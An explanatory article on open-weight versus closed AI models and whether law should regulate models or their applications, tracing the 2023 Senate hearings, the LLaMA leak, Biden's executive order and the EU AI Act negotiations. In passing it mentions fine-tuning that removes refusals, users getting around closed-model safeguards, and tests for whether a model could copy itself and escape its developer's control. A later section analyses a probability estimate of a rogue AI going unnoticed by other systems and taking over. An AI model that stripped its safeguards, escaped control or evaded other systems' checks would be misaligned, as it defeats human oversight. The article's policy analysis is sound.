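# Open and closed AI models, and whether regulation should target models or their applications

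## Open and closed models, and the points at which a rule can apply

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is open-weight when its developer has published the trained model for anyone to download. It is closed when the developer keeps the model and lets others use it only through a service. Governments and researchers disagree about whether developers should be free to publish very capable models. They also disagree about whether AI law should govern general-purpose models themselves or only the products and uses that people build on them, such as a diagnostic tool or a program that screens job applicants. These are different disputes, but since 2023 people have often argued them together.

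### Training, weights and services

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the developer runs a vast amount of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files containing the weights. Anyone with these files and enough computing power can run the model without anything further from the developer.

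Such a model has no single purpose. Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that the same language model can correct grammar, translate or write phishing emails. Researchers call models this broad "foundation models", and the term in EU law is "general-purpose AI models". A firm can adapt one to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as X-ray images. Developers also fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests, and other people can undo those refusals with further fine-tuning.

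Most people use AI models through larger products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. Other companies can build products on a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back while the weights stay with the developer.

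In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model that handles text and speech, and publishes the weights. A medical software firm downloads them, fine-tunes the model on records of emergency visits, and sells hospitals a triage tool that ranks arriving patients by urgency based on their speech. A fraudster downloads the same weights and uses them to imitate the voice of a pensioner's grandson, claiming to be in trouble and need money.

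### The gradient of release

A company can keep a model entirely in-house, let anybody copy it, or choose one of several options in between. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, set out six levels of access in 2023.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, beyond reading what the developer announces | DeepMind's Gopher |
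| Gradual or staged | Use successive versions, while the developer studies the risks between releases | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months of 2019 |
| Hosted | Type requests into a site or app that the developer runs | Midjourney's image generator |
| Cloud or API | Connect their own software to the model, and sometimes fine-tune it on the developer's servers | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and change the model on their own machines | Meta's OPT-175B |
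| Fully open | Do the same, with the training data and code to hand as well | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

The further down the table a model sits, the more thoroughly outside researchers can examine it and the less control its developer has over what people do with it. Control drops most sharply between API access and download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for risky behaviour, limit the number of requests or close an account. Once the weights are out, it can do none of this to someone running a private copy. Developers sometimes vet the people who may download a model, but Solaiman considers this unreliable because researchers pass copies to one another. Weights can also leak when a developer starts with hosted access only, as those of the image model Stable Diffusion did 12 days after hosted access began.

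Later writers have changed the categories on the scale but kept that dividing line. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a 2023 policy brief from Stanford University, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues dropped staged release, which describes a timetable more than a kind of access. They separated plain API access from access that includes fine-tuning, and fully open models with restrictions on use from those without. Bengio and colleagues kept this version and updated the examples, listing Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as closed models and Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 as open-weight models. They also stress that publication is irreversible. Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, which stops many casual users, but not anyone who already has a copy.

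### Why most "open-source" models are only open-weight

People often call any downloadable model open-source, but the term has a strict meaning in software. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, published one for AI. Under that definition, everyone must be free to use an open-source AI system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer must supply the parameters (which include the weights), the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

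The definition lets developers keep training data private where the law prevents sharing. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Initiative says it wanted open-source AI to be possible in fields such as medicine, where a developer cannot share patient records but can describe them closely enough for a hospital to assemble a matching set of its own. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the definition "terrible". He argues that training data are the source code of a neural network, so it makes no sense to allow secret data. The Initiative rejects the comparison because developers do not necessarily go back to the original data when they modify a trained model. Schneier is right that some data can stay hidden. He also objects to secret "mechanisms", but the definition requires developers to provide the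 full training code and a complete description of all the data.

Few well-known models meet even this standard. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had legal terms that conflicted with it, or both. Llama 2's licence, for instance, restricts use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

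Licences are probably the smaller obstacle today. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face carried permissive licences, mostly ones written for open-source software. The code and the data are usually missing. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models that disclosed their training data drew over 79% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. Developers have reason to withhold this information, since training details help competitors and published data shows potential plaintiffs whose work was used. Bommasani and colleagues call this legal exposure a perverse incentive, because a developer that used the same data without disclosing it runs less legal risk.

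The distinction matters more to some people than to others. The fraudster needs only the weights, and the medical software firm can fine-tune with them alone. But a hospital cannot tell from the weights whether the original training data under-represented elderly patients. IT-Online reported in July 2026 that the Open Source Initiative considers open weights acceptable for some low-stakes uses but insufficient for healthcare. The argument about misuse is therefore mostly about weights, while the one about transparency depends much more on data and code.

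### Four points at which a rule can apply

In the hypothetical case, a legislator could regulate the model, the company that developed it, the triage tool, or the people who use the technology.

A rule on the model imposes duties based on the model's properties, regardless of how anyone later uses it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and protect them against theft and tampering. It identifies these models partly by the amount of computation used to train them. Such a rule would apply when the model is trained and published. The developer could comply, since it can check before publication how readily the model clones a stranger's voice, but it could not check how well a future triage tool built on the model will rank patients at a hospital it does not know. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes the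 same point about banking. A developer can document known biases in its training data, but probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

A rule on the company applies according to the firm's size or activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that duties begin when a developer's yearly spending on AI research, or on computing power, passes a set level. The law could then cover conduct that isn't tied to a single model, such as how the firm guards its research secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff. In the example, this rule would cover the training and the decision to publish, and the developer would again have to comply. The medical software firm would be too small to be covered.

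Rules on applications depend on what a product is for. *Annex III* of the EU AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The firm that sells a triage tool would have to show that the tool meets safety requirements before a hospital could use it. The hospital, which EU law calls the deployer, would have to follow the supplier's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, ensure the quality of the input data, monitor the tool and keep logs, and stop using it if risks appear. The duties for triage start on 2 December 2027, according to Validaitor, a compliance vendor. If the tool ranks a patient with a heart attack as non-urgent, this rule covers the failure most directly, and the firm and the hospital are the parties able to prevent it. The rule does not cover the fraud at all, because the fraudster has put no regulated product on the market.

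That leaves the law on users. Tricking a pensioner out of money is a crime whatever tool is used, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that identity fraud is already illegal. A fraudster could obey the law but does not intend to, so enforcement depends on someone tracing and catching them, which is harder when the voice came from a model running on a private computer.

These targets can overlap. The medical software firm, for example, has both changed the model's weights by fine-tuning it and built a product. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) call such firms downstream developers and observe that they can add dangerous abilities or weaken safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. A law could place duties on these firms, which are numerous and often small, or require the original developer to limit what they can change. Williams and colleagues expect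 that the original developer will need to have duties, and that downstream developers will need direct rules where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

Courts and regulators have also had to decide where a model ends. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose defining a model as its trained weights and network design, and a system as the model plus everything around it, including the interface. They describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers, not the underlying model, because components they had added had elicited the content. By contrast, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. Sun and colleagues note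 that the data may already have been embedded in the model, which the disclosures did not change.

### Two questions that merged

The choice between open and closed models determines who may hold the weights, while the choice between regulating models and regulating applications determines who owes the legal duty. The two choices are largely independent. The hospital would owe the same five duties if its triage tool ran on a closed model through an API, and a government could require tests of every powerful model and still let developers publish those that pass. But a government that regulates only applications cannot restrict the publication of weights, because a developer publishes them before any application exists.

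The questions merged because many proposed duties assume that a developer can control what happens after release. Suppose the law made the developer in the example responsible for preventing fraud with its model. If the model were closed, the developer could require a credit card at sign-up, refuse suspicious requests, trace a cloned voice to the account that made it, and close the account. Bommasani and colleagues list the card and the tracing among the deterrents that closed services can offer, but leave open whether they would stop such scams. If the developer had published the weights, it could forbid fraud in a licence or use policy, but the fraudster could ignore it. Only 21.2% of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined referred to a use policy.

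The same holds for honest users. If someone finds a flaw in a closed model, its developer can fix it for every customer at once. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make the medical software firm install it. The developer also cannot guarantee a watermark, a hidden signal that marks a recording as machine-made, because current methods for language models do not survive changes to the model.

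Bommasani and colleagues argue that a law can burden open developers more heavily without mentioning openness. If a developer is liable for whatever others do with its model or with altered versions of it, the surest way to limit that liability is not to release the weights. People who want models to stay open therefore have a reason to prefer rules on applications, even if they have no strong view on where regulation belongs in general.

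Closed developers have more control over their models than open developers do, but not full control, because users find ways around the safeguards. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by experts from companies, universities and civil society, adds that a closed model loses much of its safety advantage if its developer neither monitors its use nor enforces its terms. Some duties are also feasible whether or not a developer goes on to publish the weights. It can test a model, document it and report the results before release, while it still holds the only copy.

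## How the dispute took shape in 2023

### A leak, a hearing and a letter

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, the largest of which had 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented the release as a way to help researchers who lacked the computing infrastructure to study such models. Approved researchers and government organisations could download the weights. Solaiman had called this kind of vetting unreliable earlier that month, and within days somebody posted the weights on 4chan and BitTorrent. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) described an existing dispute among researchers. Some wanted more outsiders to be able to test models for flaws and biases, while others feared that bad actors would tamper with any public model.

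A Senate Judiciary subcommittee opened a series of hearings on AI law on 16 May. Its chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and read by a software clone of his voice. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), two of the three witnesses proposed quite different targets for the law.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wanted rules on models. He proposed a new federal agency that would license the development and release of models above a capability threshold and could revoke those licences. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape their developer's control, and independent auditors would check compliance. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked him which systems the law should cover, Altman said that a threshold based on training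 computation would be easiest, though it would have to change over time. He preferred to define the systems by their capabilities, such as influencing a person's beliefs or behaviour, or helping to create new biological agents. He told another senator that he wanted licences because of where the technology was heading, and that current models did not need them.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked Congress for what IBM calls "precision regulation". Congress would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the uses that put people most at risk. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, companies would also have to assess the system's effects on the public and show how it performed on tests for bias. Montgomery wanted the law to apply at "the point at which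 technology meets society" and cited the EU's draft AI Act as an example of this approach.

Senator Lindsey Graham, the committee's senior Republican, asked IBM's Montgomery whether AI needed its own agency, and she said she didn't think so. He asked whether the tools should need a licence, and she said some of them potentially should. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that a law could sort uses in advance, since the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Later, when Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine needing a specialised agency, Montgomery said "absolutely". She softened IBM's position from her opening statement under questioning, although she kept returning to rules on uses.

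The third witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, agreed with Altman about the agency and the licences. He wanted a safety review before any system reached 100 million people, modelled on the approval of new medicines. He also warned that the plan could lead to regulatory capture, by which he meant rules so burdensome that only big companies could meet them. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, thought agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee. He preferred to let people sue if they had been harmed.

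Open models came up mainly as something to protect from the new rules. Altman said repeatedly that the law should not slow down open-source projects, start-ups or independent researchers, and that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He did not explain what should happen if someone wanted to publish a model above the licensing threshold. Nobody mentioned LLaMA, and no company known chiefly for publishing its models testified, though Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, sent a letter for the record.

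Blumenthal and Hawley raised the matter themselves three weeks later, in a letter of 6 June to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (US Senate, 2023). They wrote that Meta should have known its model would spread, and that it appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They compared LLaMA with ChatGPT, which refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needs money to get out of trouble. LLaMA wrote the note. The products were not alike, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests and Meta had released LLaMA without comparable training, but the senators were largely complaining about that difference.

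They had little evidence of actual harm from LLaMA. They mentioned people using it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot built on it, which its makers took down after it gave wrong and troubling answers. They conceded that the full scope of possible abuse was not yet known. They also gave open source considerable credit for letting outsiders find and fix flaws and for keeping a few companies from dominating the field. They concluded only that, with the technology of the time, developers could update and control centralised models more effectively than open-source ones when abuse occurred. Two of their nine questions concerned the policy that might follow. They asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API or a closed test environment, and whether it had any rule for withholding models above a certain capability or size.

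*Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, from the technology news site VentureBeat, cited experts who saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment, while Meta restated its commitment to open science. Soon afterward, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described reports that the company was preparing to allow commercial use of the model.

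### Llama 2 and the licensing framework

On 18 July Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and allowed businesses as well as researchers to use them free of charge. Meta (2023) reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model. The company now argued that openness was safer because thousands of outside developers would stress-test the models and help fix them. It had also taken some of the precautions that the senators had found missing. Testers inside and outside the company had tried to provoke the chat versions into harmful answers, and Meta issued a guide for developers and a policy that prohibited certain uses. However, it also published the pretrained model on which it had built the chat versions.

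The release made it harder to think of open models as the work of volunteers and small laboratories, the people Altman had asked Congress to spare, because one of the world's largest companies was now giving away a model for commercial use. The open and closed sides of the industry also overlapped, because Meta's preferred partner was Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, which now offered Llama 2 on its cloud service.

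Over the same months, researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes published *Frontier AI Regulation*, the fullest case for rules on the most capable models. Meanwhile, the computer scientist Andrew Ng and the AI educator Jeremy Howard became prominent opponents of such rules.

In September, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a five-part plan for Congress to enact. The first part, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. As quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023), the regime would cover "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. The first category resembled Altman's proposal. The second borrowed Montgomery's test of use but applied it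 to licensing, which she had mostly resisted.

The framework also included Hawley's idea of lawsuits, letting both the oversight body and private individuals enforce the rules, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). In *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, Blumenthal and Hawley also proposed that deployers using AI for consequential decisions notify the people affected, who would have a right to human review. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of the year. Congress passed no licensing law that year, and the first American rule aimed at powerful models came from the president.

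### The executive order, Bletchley and the AI Alliance

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered both AI models and their uses, on 30 October 2023. It instructed federal agencies on AI in areas such as housing, healthcare and the government's own work. For the most powerful models, the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from industry for national defence. Developers would have to tell the government when they were training such a model, how they were protecting its weights, and what their safety tests had found.

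Until the Commerce Department adopted a better definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning the computer's additions and multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. By public estimates, no general-purpose model then available had reached the higher threshold. The order required reports but not a licence, so a developer that had filed its reports could still publish the model's weights.

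Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult industry, researchers and the public about powerful models with widely available weights, and then to report on their benefits and risks and recommend policy. This separated the two disputes that the senators' letter had combined. The government would start collecting information about powerful models at once, whether open or closed, and decide later whether openness required further measures.

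President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued. This ended the presidential instruction on which the reporting duty rested.

Two days after Biden signed the order, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, have a particularly strong responsibility for making them safe. The signatories did not call for licences or limits on publishing weights. Supporters of open models had feared that the summit would push governments towards such restrictions, and as it opened, a group convened by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published a joint letter defending open models.

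On 5 December IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group of more than 50 companies, universities and research bodies that promotes open development of AI. The first members included Hugging Face, Stability AI, Intel and AMD, but not OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. IBM had asked the Senate in May for rules on uses of AI, while Meta had spent the year publishing model weights and responding to criticism of it. The alliance gave a formal organisation to the coalition that had been forming since the spring, which opposed rules on models and supported open release.

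### The negotiation over the EU AI Act

Europe had been debating the same questions for longer, and the outcome would shape a law. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate risky applications. The Act would not regulate a general-purpose model until someone used it for a listed purpose, such as hiring. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then considered placing duties directly on developers of general-purpose AI, including risk management, technical documentation, and standards of accuracy and cybersecurity.

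Alex Engler, a research fellow at the Brookings Institution, criticized the idea in Brookings' *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (August 2022). He objected mainly to the effect on people who give their models away. He thought neither of the two exemptions in the Council's draft that might have covered them would work. One was for models used only for research, but open-source developers generally want others to build things with their work. The other was for developers who banned misuse and managed to prevent it, but nobody can prevent misuse after releasing the weights. Engler wanted the EU to return to the Commission's approach and leave open models alone until someone put them to a high-risk use. VentureBeat's *EU AI Act's possible open source regulation sparks Twitter debate* reported that he was surprised by how much argument the article caused.

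The Council adopted its position in December 2022. It kept requirements for general-purpose AI but left the Commission to work out later how they would apply. ChatGPT had appeared a week earlier, and over the following months the European Parliament wrote much more detailed rules.

The Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. Under them, before putting any foundation model on the market, its developer would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with independent experts taking part. The developer would also have to control the quality of the training data, test the model throughout development, register it in an EU database, and give companies building on it the documents they needed to comply with the Act. Developers of models that generate text or images would also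 have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

These duties applied to foundation models of any size, whether open or closed. The Parliament exempted many free and open-source AI components from the Act, but excluded foundation models from that exemption. In its *AI Act Trilogue Recommendations* (2023), the Polish Confederation Lewiatan, an employers' organisation, asked for this exclusion to be removed. Groups that publish models also lobbied. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* cited Engler and presented open development as a way of holding AI to account. Much of the wider industry opposed any model-level rules. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, led 15 associations in asking negotiators to regulate only high-risk applications of foundation models.

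The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on a single text in closed meetings known as trilogues. By the autumn they were moving towards tiered rules, with the heaviest duties for the most powerful models. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reported that negotiators had already agreed on this approach when the three largest member states opposed it.

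In November, France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in a short paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", since the inherent risks lay in the applications. They thought binding rules suited general-purpose AI systems better than the models inside them, and they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models.

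The paper contained one obligation, although some commentators described the plan as simply voluntary. Every developer of a foundation model would have to publish a model card, a document explaining how the model works, what it can do and where its limits lie. The card might follow existing industry practice and give the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A public body could help write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report competitors that broke the code. There would be no penalties at first. The EU could add them after an observation period, but only if developers had repeatedly failed to correct breaches of the transparency rules, and only after a further study of what had gone wrong.

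The governments also rejected any tiered system. Their plan would have covered more models than the stricter tiers of such a system, but it would have required very little of the most powerful ones. They did not ask for special treatment of open models.

By most accounts, two young companies strongly influenced this position. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, had published the weights of its first model in September. One of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, sold its models to companies and public bodies and had mostly kept them closed. Both companies campaigned against binding rules on foundation models, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should remain a product safety law. Both hoped to catch up with much larger American rivals and feared that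 duties on models would make this harder. Openness cannot have been their common interest, since Aleph Alpha's models were mostly closed.

It is difficult to establish from outside how far the companies changed their governments' minds. The paper names neither of them, but it refers to helping "European players" to emerge in a global race. According to The Decoder, Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications instead of the technology if it wanted to play in the "top AI league". It is also unclear how much a tiered law would have affected Mistral at the time. Its published model had only 7 billion weights and would probably have fallen well below any threshold for the most powerful systems. The company's objection makes more sense if it was concerned about the models it meant to build next.

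The paper put the agreement on tiers in doubt with only weeks left in the negotiation. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that an Act without rules on foundation models would be a historic failure. Members of the Parliament refused to drop those rules, and the final round of talks began on 6 December.

Late on 8 December, the negotiators reached a deal that kept both binding duties on models and the tiers. All general-purpose models would face transparency obligations, and those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, would by default face heavier duties as well. Fines would back both sets of duties. The three governments had lost on the principle but got part of what they wanted. Developers could show compliance through codes of practice written with the industry's help, and open models below the upper tier would be exempt from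 some of the paperwork.

France continued to express doubts for several weeks, until the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text on 2 February 2024. On 26 February Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which included a small investment, and released Mistral Large, then its most capable model, without publishing the weights.

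## The case for regulating applications rather than models

France, Germany and Italy argued in 2023 that the risks of AI lie in its applications. They had young companies to promote, but the argument does not depend on that motive. Several researchers, the British government and IBM made versions of it the same year, each stressing different parts. The strongest version of the argument has five premises.

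1. Risk depends on use. One model can summarise an article for a student or recommend a drug dose to a nurse, and nobody can judge its safety without knowing which.
2. No one can make a general-purpose tool incapable of harm. A developer that must rule out all misuse has to cripple its model or keep people from using it directly.
3. A model's size is a poor measure of its danger. People can do serious harm with small models, and they mostly use large ones for harmless work.
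4. The law can already reach those who cause harm. Regulators of medicine, lending and transport know their own fields, and courts can hold people liable for what they do with a tool.
5. A burden on a model slows everything that people might build with it, including uses nobody has thought of yet. A burden on one kind of application slows only that kind.

If all this is right, the law should apply when someone uses a model for a particular purpose, and it could be strict about that use.

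### Motors and blenders

Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, put the best-known version of the argument to a Senate forum in December 2023. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* compares AI models to electric motors. The motor is a technology, and a blender or an electric car that contains one is an application. Regulators can list what might go wrong with a blender and require a fix, but they can do little about a motor whose purpose they don't know. Ng likewise considers a trained model in a company's data centre to be a technology, which becomes an application when engineers turn it into something like medical diagnosis software.

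Ng objected in particular to the computation threshold in President Biden's executive order, which he compared to regulating motors by horsepower. He conceded that a 100-horsepower motor, which could drive a car, can do more damage than the 2-horsepower motor in a powerful blender. But either could run the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory or power an armed drone. A small model, like a large one, can give bad medical advice or produce disinformation.

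These examples show that a size threshold will miss some dangers. A government might still want to look first at the largest models, because new abilities tend to appear there. Ng's own scheme also relies on a rough measure. He would rank applications by their nature (how bad a failure could be) and their reach (how many people use them). A medical device ranks high by nature because it can kill someone. A chat service with 100 million users ranks far above a research project with 100 users in reach. He points out that American workplace safety rules are already stricter for large employers, and that companies with many users can usually afford to comply.

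Regulating by reach, meaning the number of users, works well for harms that add up user by user, such as misinformation or biased lending. It works less well for rare disasters, because even one user out of 100 could want to make a pathogen. It is also hard to apply to open-weight models, because their developers often don't know how many people are running them.

Ng did want new duties for the largest platforms. He suggested that chatbots posing as a boyfriend or girlfriend might be manipulating lonely people for profit, and that the public might find out only by luck, as it had with several harms from social media. He wrote that even YouTube's employees were not broadly aware that tuning recommendations for engagement had amplified hateful content. He therefore supported PATA, a proposed law that would open social media platforms to outside scrutiny, and wanted Congress to extend it to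 any company that delivers content to a large audience. Government agencies, academics and journalists could then obtain information from these companies. He also asked for more money for federal agencies to study AI risks and estimate how likely they are.

He would exempt the models from regulation partly for economic reasons. On a panel that November, recorded in the World Economic Forum's *State of Generative AI* (2023), he described software that reads customers' emails and sends each to the right department. A good team once needed about six months to build it. With a foundation model, he said, hundreds of thousands of people could build it in perhaps a week. Any delay or expense that regulation imposed on the model would affect all of them.

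The following year Ng applied the comparison to liability. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) he attacked SB 1047, a California bill that he thought could make developers liable if someone used their models to cause damage of $500 million or more. If motor manufacturers had to pay for every harmful use of a motor, he wrote, they would close down or make motors too weak for most purposes. That might mean fewer guided bombs, but it would also mean no dialysis machines. This is a strong objection to making developers liable for everything that users do, but a weaker one to requiring reasonable precautions, a duty that manufacturers of many products already owe.

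### One chance in ten million

Ng is willing to wait for applications partly because he thinks catastrophe is very unlikely. His Senate statement includes a sample calculation of the risk that AI "takes over" and causes human extinction within 100 years. He breaks the disaster into three steps, gives each a maximum probability and multiplies the probabilities. The last column below multiplies each of his figures by ten.

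| Step | Ng's upper estimate | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | 0.1% | 1% |
| Other leading systems fail to identify it and help stop it | 1% | 10% |
| It gains the means to kill everyone, such as access to nuclear weapons | 1% | 10% |
| All three | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |

Because the probabilities of the three steps are multiplied, a tenfold error in each produces a thousandfold error in the result. Ng observes that his figure implies AI would cause extinction about once in a billion years. A figure a thousand times higher would imply once in a million years, or a 1 in 10,000 chance per century. With some eight billion people alive, that is equivalent, on average, to 800,000 deaths a century, and many governments regulate much smaller dangers.

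The multiplication is also valid only if the later figures are conditional probabilities. Write A, B and C for the three steps. The chance that all of them happen is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The second factor has to be the chance that other systems fail to stop a rogue system once one has gone rogue. That could be much higher than the chance of such a failure in general. If companies train their leading systems by similar methods on similar data, the flaw that corrupted one may also have corrupted the systems that were supposed to catch it. A system that has already got past all the others is also probably unusually capable, which makes the third step more likely. If the first figure stays at 0.1%, but the second is 50% and the third 10%, the result is 1 in 20,000. That is 500 times Ng's estimate, with the same assumption about how often AI goes wrong to begin with.

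Ng offered the calculation to illustrate a method, and admitted that some of its assumptions were debatable. The method is useful because people who disagree with the result have to say which step they dispute. His support for the first figure is thin, because he cites the good behaviour of AI systems in 2023 for an estimate that covers a century. The estimate also covers only one route to extinction, and a full estimate would have to add the others.

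He gave no figures for biological weapons or cyberattacks. He compared asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon to asking it how to win an Olympic medal, where the advice may be good but the work remains very hard. He expected an early warning, since drug companies would probably be producing new cures quickly and cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist could use AI to design a dangerous organism. On cyberattacks, he thought tools for finding security flaws would favour defenders, who can repair the flaws. He allowed for an exception when the two sides are badly matched, as when a foreign state with advanced AI attacks a regional bank.

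### Regulating use rather than development

Jeremy Howard's case for regulating applications does not depend on the risk from AI being low. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023), a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, distinguishes development, which is training a model, from usage, which is making it part of a system that does something. A model by itself is a mathematical function that turns one set of numbers into another. It cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it, so in Howard's view developing one cannot be a harmful activity. He thinks the law should hold responsible anyone who uses a model to do harm, and the model's developer only if the developer was negligent or contributed directly.

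Howard argues that if AI never becomes overwhelmingly powerful, ordinary liability law can deal with misuse. If it does, he thinks regulating models would make matters worse, because the only way to guarantee that nobody misuses a general-purpose model is to deny the public direct access to it, which would leave a few companies with dangerous power.

Instead, he supports the EU's rules for high-risk applications and would have developers disclose how they built their models and datasets, much as food companies print nutrition labels. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure, such as a chemical laboratory, would have to declare it, and some connections would need safety checks in advance. Governments could also secure the equipment an attacker would need, such as benchtop DNA printers if they could produce a dangerous pathogen. He admits this would be a big job, but thinks it would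 be smaller and less intrusive than controlling the world's computers.

The DNA printer is probably his best example, because securing it would help regardless of which model an attacker used, or whether they used one at all. His claim about development is weaker. Even if training a model hurts no one, the developer may be the last party able to prevent a later harm, especially if it is about to publish the weights. The law already restricts who can make explosives, before any harm occurs.

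In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), Ng credited Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, with making the same distinction between technology and applications. LeCun put more weight on the freedom of research. According to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*, he told the Intelligence Committee in September 2023 that scientists should be able to exchange trained models as quickly and freely as they exchange ideas and publications. On that view, limiting the release of a model restricts science much as limiting the publication of a paper would.

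IBM applied the idea to legislation. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), the written version of what she told senators that May, Montgomery compares AI to a wrench. A worker can use one to assemble a desk or an aeroplane, and the safety rules depend on which. IBM had been promoting this "precision regulation" since 2020, according to American Banker's *How would new regulations on advanced AI affect banks*, so it was not a response to ChatGPT. Montgomery argued that it would be a serious error to make an exception for generative AI and regulate it apart from any application.

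Her proposal nevertheless included a rule on models, which would require developers to disclose technical information about how they had built a model, how well it performed and what data they had used to train it. IBM therefore opposed licences and safety approval for models but accepted duties of disclosure. Howard also accepts disclosure about models, in the form of nutrition labels.

Montgomery wavered at the hearing over whether to create a new agency, but later argued in The Hill that Congress should make better use of existing ones (Montgomery, 2023). On the day of the hearing, the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, had favored existing agencies because regulators need to know the industry they oversee, and harm in consumer finance is very different from harm in healthcare. It added that the United States had never created a federal agency for the internet.

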